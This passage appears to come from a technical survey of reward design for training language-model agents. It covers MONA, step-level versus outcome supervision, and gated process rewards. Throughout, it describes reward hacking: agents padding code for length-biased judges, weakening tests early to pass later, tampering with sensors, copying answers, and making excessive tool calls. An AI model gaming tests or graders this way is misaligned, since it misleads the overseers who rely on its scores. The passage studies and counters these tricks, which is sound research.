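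Padding can also return if the check on the finished product favours length. When the Qwen Team trained models to build web pages, judges that looked at source code and screenshots gave higher scores to longer code, and the models learned to write more of it. A judge that scored recordings of a program clicking and typing on the page avoided this and led to better results on held-out tasks.

### MONA: approval instead of later reward

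Some tricks need preparation. An agent might weaken a test early in a task and benefit only when the test runs at the end. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that follow it, so the agent can learn such a plan. *MONA* (Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes that credit. The agent chooses each action to maximise only

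r^I + r^A,

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the approval of an overseer, who estimates how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Later rewards don't count towards earlier actions. The agent can still act with the future in mind, but the foresight comes from the overseer.

Suppose an agent writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and receives a reward of 1 if the program passes. The program passes thorough tests 60 percent of the time and trivial tests every time, so ordinary training gives thorough tests an average credit of 0.6 and trivial tests 1. Under MONA, the reward for writing the tests is only the overseer's approval, perhaps 0.8 for thorough tests and 0.1 for trivial ones. The overseer only has to recognise poor tests and doesn't have to notice a plan to cheat.

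Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on two-step tasks for language models and on a longer task in a simple grid world, where the agent could tamper with a sensor. It prevented multi-step reward hacking that ordinary reinforcement learning produced. SCoRe, the self-correction method, similarly gives the first answer no credit for the second.

However, an agent trained this way can't learn from its own success that an odd-looking action was a good idea. If an action leads to success twenty steps later and the overseer doesn't foresee this, training won't encourage it. The overseer also has to judge individual actions, which takes more work than one check at the end. And the agent can still learn single actions that look better than they are. The method's stated aim is to replace multi-step reward hacking with this single-step kind, which is easier to address.

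A progress reward compares the scores of the states before and after an action, while an overseer's approval depends on where they expect the action to lead. An overseer can approve of pulling the furniture into the middle of a dirty room because they expect it to help with cleaning, even though it lowers the measured score. The overseer has to decide before seeing later results, so that those results don't affect the reward.

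Signed differences and MONA also handle loops differently. Signed differences subtract the reward for cleaning when the robot dumps the dirt back. MONA gives dumping no credit for the cleaning that follows, so the robot has no reason to make more work for itself, and an overseer who disapproves of dumping gives it a reason not to. But approvals don't have to add up to the value of the final state. An overseer who approves of every diligent-looking step has created an activity reward, like the judge in the movie trailer experiment.

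### Should trainers check the steps or the result?

The main argument for checking steps is that a wrong final answer doesn't show where the mistake is. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves a theorem based on this about how many examples it takes to train a verifier. The proof uses n hypothetical systems that write n-step solutions and succeed equally often, but each has its weak point at a different step. Only step labels can distinguish them. Training on final answers alone takes more examples than training on step labels, by a factor that grows as n/ln n, which is about 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100.

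Supporters of outcome supervision can reply that training data rarely look like this worst case. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) shows that learning from total rewards is not inherently much harder than learning from rewards for each step, provided that the data cover the relevant situations and actions well enough. Similarly, someone with enough restaurant bills can work out the price of each dish, unless two dishes always appear together. *The Deterministic Horizon* accepts that outcome supervision can be as efficient as supervising each step when nobody can verify that every step in a solution is necessary.

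Fewer examples don't always mean less work. If each example is a complete solution with a label for every step, 20-step solutions need 6.7 times fewer examples but 20 labels for each, or about three times as many labels in total. Checking steps then saves money only if a step costs less than a third as much to check as a final answer, and it often costs more. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) notes that deciding whether a step is valid may take a human expert or formal verification, and considers labelling only every k-th step as a compromise.

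*Let's Verify Step by Step* measures the benefit of locating mistakes separately from the benefit of checking the result better. It trained small reward models on three kinds of feedback and used each to choose the best of 500 solutions. Labels for individual steps worked best. A large reward model's judgement of the whole solution came second, and checking the final answer came last, partly because some solutions reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Judging the result better therefore closed only part of the gap between final-answer checks and step labels. The experiment tested only choosing solutions, though, and the padding described earlier shows that step scores that are good for choosing can be bad rewards for training.

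The same trade-off arises with safety. A check on the final state can't detect a copied solution, but a judge of the steps gives the model something else to exploit. The Qwen Team's monitor avoids part of this problem by examining the steps only to impose penalties. An agent can't raise its reward by adding good-looking steps, but it can still gain from a shortcut that isn't on the monitor's list.

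### Process credit only for correct results

Another compromise, which researchers call gating, is to give credit for the process only when the result is right. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a small model that learned to answer questions with a search tool. Its reward added several terms to a correctness score, including a bonus for basing answers on the retrieved text and penalties for repeated searches. By step 1,000, the training reward had risen to about 0.50, but the share of held-out questions it answered exactly right had fallen from 26.8 to 19.9 percent.

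Verma then multiplied the extra terms by a gate. If f is the correctness score, between 0 and 1, and b is the sum of the extra terms, the reward is

f + f·σ(f)·b, where σ(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)).

The gate f·σ(f) is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when f is 0.5 and 0.73 for a right answer. A wrong answer with b = 0.6 scored 0.6 under the old reward and scores 0 under the new one, while a right answer with the same b scores 1.44. According to Verma, the new reward stopped the reward hacking. Rewarding only correctness failed in this setting because the model made excessive tool calls and training collapsed. The comparison is only suggestive, since these were small-budget runs with one kind of agent.

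The gate also switches off penalties, so a model that makes thirty pointless searches and then gives a completely wrong answer isn't penalized for the searches. And if the penalties for a right answer add up to more than about 1.37, it scores lower than a wrong one, so a designer has to keep them small. Verma points out a more basic limit. If almost every answer is wrong, the gate is almost always closed and the model can't learn anything from the extra terms, even though these are exactly the cases where training on partial progress is useful.

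*MiMo-V2.6* uses a stricter gate on some of its coding tasks. It multiplies the test result, 0 or 1, by a score for the quality of the code and another for how the agent worked. A passing attempt with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 earns 0.72, and a failing one earns 0 whatever its scores. As with Tan and colleagues' method, the model can still learn from differences in quality when every attempt in a group passes.

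A gate accepts any attempt that passes the tests, including one that copied the answer, so Xiaomi's online grader for other coding tasks corrects the test results before it compares attempts. Suppose a group of four contains an honest pass, a copied pass and two failures. If both passes earn 1, the average is 0.5 and each pass has an advantage (its reward minus the average) of 0.5. If the grader changes the copied pass to 0, the average drops to 0.25, which gives the honest pass an advantage of 0.75 and the copied one −0.25. Training then discourages the copying.
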